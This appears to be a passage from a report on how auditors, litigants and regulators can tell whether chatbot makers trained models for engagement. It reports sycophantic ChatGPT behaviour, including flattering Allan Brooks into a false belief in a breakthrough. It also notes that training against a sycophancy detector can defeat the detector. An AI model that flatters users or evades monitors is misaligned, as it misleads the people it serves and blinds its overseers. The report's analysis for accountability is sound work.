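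Fel and colleagues also show that when a developer trains a model to lower such a signal, the original detector can stop working even though the model still represents the concept. A new detector fitted to the trained model recovered the concept in most settings, so an auditor who inherits a company's sycophancy detector should fit a new one.

### Why a trait was rewarded

Even if all of these methods indicate that training favoured warm answers, the raters may have been either annotators following a style guide or users whose clicks the company collected to increase return visits. The answers and labels could look the same in both cases.

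Sometimes the data contain a clue, such as the preference for goodbyes in Meta's heart reactions. A column recording each label's source would be better evidence, as would the annotators' instructions. If the developer combined several reward models, the auditor also needs the weight given to each.

Retraining can show how much a known training signal affected a model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 training runs that either emphasised or suppressed a value, plus a neutral baseline. Of the 20 runs that emphasised a value, 19 produced models more sycophantic than the baseline, and all 20 that suppressed one produced less sycophantic models. Most of the individual differences were too small to distinguish from chance, so an auditor with only one retrained model might have learned little from it. To test for an engagement signal this way, an auditor would need several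 runs with the signal and several without, and would first need the company to disclose that the signal existed.

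## What company documents, lawsuits and regulators can reveal

A developer's own records can show directly whether someone at the company decided to reward engagement. The public has seen few such records, though Meta's researchers did publish the weight they gave to predicted hearts. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's use of engagement metrics comes from the company's short statements, journalists' interviews with its staff, and lawsuits that are still at an early stage.

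### How close a record comes to the model

A growth target, such as the 5% rise in daily users that OpenAI sought in late 2025, is evidence that a company had a motive to shape its model's outputs for engagement, but not that it did so. A launch document is stronger evidence if it records that the company chose one candidate model over another because more users came back the next day. A training file that lists predicted return visits among the rewards is stronger still.

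Even a list of exact reward weights can mislead. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and predicted return visits have a weight of 0.2. If two typical answers to the same question differ by 0.1 in helpfulness and by 1.0 in predicted returns, helpfulness changes the total reward by 0.08 and predicted returns change it by 0.20, so the signal with the smaller weight has more influence. An auditor therefore also needs to know how much each score varies between answers and whether the developer rescaled the scores before adding them.

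Written launch policies have a similar weakness, because a company can list accuracy first and still choose models by retention. Suppose that in 30 of 40 launch decisions, the candidate with better retention also made fewer factual errors. An auditor can learn little about the company's priorities from those decisions. If the company chose the candidate with better retention in nine of the other ten, retention probably outweighed accuracy in practice, unless those candidates were also cheaper or faster.

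### What developers say they optimise for

In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also said that it tracks how often people come back, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

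Return visits are a behavioural metric, so OpenAI does not deny in the statement that it measures engagement. It also does not say how it uses the measurements. Staff might only report them to investors, or might use them to choose between models or train one.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, includes a section headed "No other objectives". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this section as a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". What the commitment rules out depends on who decides which time is beneficial. A team that treats a return visit as proof of benefit could select models for return visits and still believe it was keeping the commitment.

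*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI has built to measure how well its models follow these rules. Such tests can show that a model breaks the rules, but a good score wouldn't show which rewards the company used to train it.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is. This also describes intended behaviour, and it gives no reward weights. Meta's paper on its AI characters is much more useful to an auditor because it names engagement as the target and explains how the team pursued it.

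### What staff told reporters

OpenAI was interested in usage figures two years before the GPT-4o update. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. He recalled that this was controversial because researchers had previously judged their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

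*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts the Wall Street Journal article that revealed that OpenAI trained on users' choices between pairs of answers. According to the Journal's sources, internal dashboards showed how much GPT-4o contributed to the number of daily users, and the company promoted the figures in staff meetings and on Slack. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". Some staff warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using the signals in later updates.

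This is good evidence that OpenAI trained on users' preferences and watched daily use closely. It is weaker evidence that the training caused the increase, since GPT-4o's ability to handle speech and images could also explain it, and the article doesn't make clear whether the figure came from an A/B test. The sources also describe users' choices between answers as part of the training, and daily use as a separate signal that the company measured afterwards. Nobody quoted in the article said that OpenAI had used return visits as a reward.

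OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. A spokeswoman said the company balances such feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The reply implies that user feedback still played a part in training, so an auditor should next ask how large a part.

OpenAI's own research also gives reason to doubt that return visits show a chatbot is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people, which OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, but it was still a poor sign that people were doing well.

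Company-wide targets are less direct evidence of what shaped a model's outputs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that OpenAI aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and fell short.

### What the lawsuits allege

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main claim is that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The eight states also allege that sycophancy and imitated emotion are evidence of an effort to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent findings.

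The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) gives the most detailed version of the engagement claim. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people in conversation regardless of truth, because longer conversations provide training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also describes how ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

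These figures describe ChatGPT's outputs but don't show what caused them. The ratio of "yes" to "no" depends on what people asked, and neither analysis compared ChatGPT with a version trained without user feedback. Florida calls sycophancy a "feature", whereas OpenAI has described the flattery in its April 2025 update as unintended.

The alleged motive is plausible but imprecise. When a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee sends more messages, OpenAI's costs rise, so the company gains mainly if the user upgrades or stays subscribed. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and that he bought one immediately. Training a model on people's conversations is also different from rewarding it for prolonging them.

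Brooks has sued OpenAI. His *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed by Tech Justice Law, alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and knew that it would harm some users.

OpenAI's reply to the eight states, quoted at length in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), concerns safety features rather than training. The company said it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. The states respond that it is far from clear this version is less dangerous.

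A complaint is only the start of a case. Florida states that it has personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes its other claims "upon information and belief", which means it believes them but lacks first-hand knowledge. It bases its claims about engagement on press reports and chat transcripts, not on reward weights or launch files.

Better evidence could emerge through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Courts often let companies keep them confidential, but some become public at trial. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had to read parts of a personal diary to the jury in May 2026. Florida quotes a diary passage about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. A comparable document about the GPT-4o launch would be much more informative for an auditor than anything in Florida's engagement claims.

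### Investigators who can demand records

Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to Character Technologies and other AI companies asking for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Six months later, a coalition of 42 subpoenaed OpenAI for records.

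Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that the subpoena covers engagement and retention strategies, sycophancy and advertising, among other subjects. Advertising matters because a company that shows adverts can earn more from longer conversations, even if users pay nothing. The subpoena is probably the most direct attempt so far to obtain the records an engagement audit needs, but the attorneys general can use the answers in a lawsuit or settlement without publishing them.

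The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, opened a broader inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. The first question listed in its announcement was how the companies make money from user engagement. The FTC also asked how they develop characters and how they test for harm before and after release.

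The FTC used section 6(b) of its founding law, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to answer, but the FTC cannot publish their trade secrets, and its reports usually combine or summarise the answers. The process can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In that time, a chatbot company would have replaced the model in question several times.

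### Which laws give an auditor access

Some of the laws below let regulators, or people whom regulators approve, see how a company trained its chatbot, but none gives every independent auditor a right to do so.

| Law | Who can obtain records | Usefulness for an engagement audit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | High for general-purpose models |
| EU Digital Services Act | Regulators, appointed auditors and approved researchers | High for designated platforms, uncertain for separate chatbots |
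| US state consumer-protection laws | Attorneys general | High, but the records may stay confidential |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Mainly people who sue after an injury | Low |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Probably low |

The EU AI Act has the most relevant disclosure rule. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers their training methods, main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The Commission can request this documentation and further information. If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

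A developer might answer the question about optimisation with one word, such as "helpfulness", so the Commission would need to ask for the individual rewards and their weights. Because the documentation describes the model, it may also omit A/B tests the company ran on the finished product. Models on the EU market before August 2025, including GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply.

The same Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Persuading someone to stop taking essential medicine might qualify, but praising a mediocre poem would not. The ban covers techniques that have this effect as well as those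 with this objective, so a regulator may not need to prove that a company used an engagement reward. A finding that the company broke the ban would therefore not establish that it had used one.

The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must study risks to society and be independent of commercial interests, which excludes most paid auditors. The Commission's detailed rules give A/B test results as an example of data they can request. These companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit and let the auditors see relevant data.

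These duties apply only to services that the Commission has designated. Instagram is one, so a researcher has a reasonable case for requesting data on the AI characters that Meta offers there. For a standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT, access depends on whether the Commission has designated it and whether the designation covers the whole chatbot or only its search function.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report to the state on their suicide-prevention measures. An early draft would have required independent audits and restricted features that encourage greater use, but legislators removed both provisions. The final law does not prohibit training for engagement. An injured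 user can sue, and might then obtain training records through discovery.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law resembles California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor checking such a plan would probably have no reason to ask how heavily the company weighted thumbs-up clicks, unless the plan classified manipulation as a severe risk.

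### Records that would settle the question

To find out whether a particular metric influenced a particular model, an auditor should ask for:

- **The version history.** This should give the dates of every change to the weights, hidden instructions, memory and model router, so that the auditor can match outputs to the right version.
- **The source of each label.** The auditor needs to know whether a preference came from an annotator, a user's click, a behavioural metric or another model, and what instructions the annotators had.
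- **The full reward configuration.** This means every reward signal, its weight, any rescaling and the spread of its scores, for earlier rounds of training as well as the latest.
- **The rules for selecting training examples.** A metric can affect the model here even if its weight in the reward is zero.
- **The launch file.** It should include the results for rejected candidates, any objections from staff and the reasons for the final choice.
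- **A controlled comparison.** The auditor needs test results for accuracy, sycophancy and emotional tone from versions trained with and without the metric. If no such comparison exists, the auditor should ask the developer to run one.
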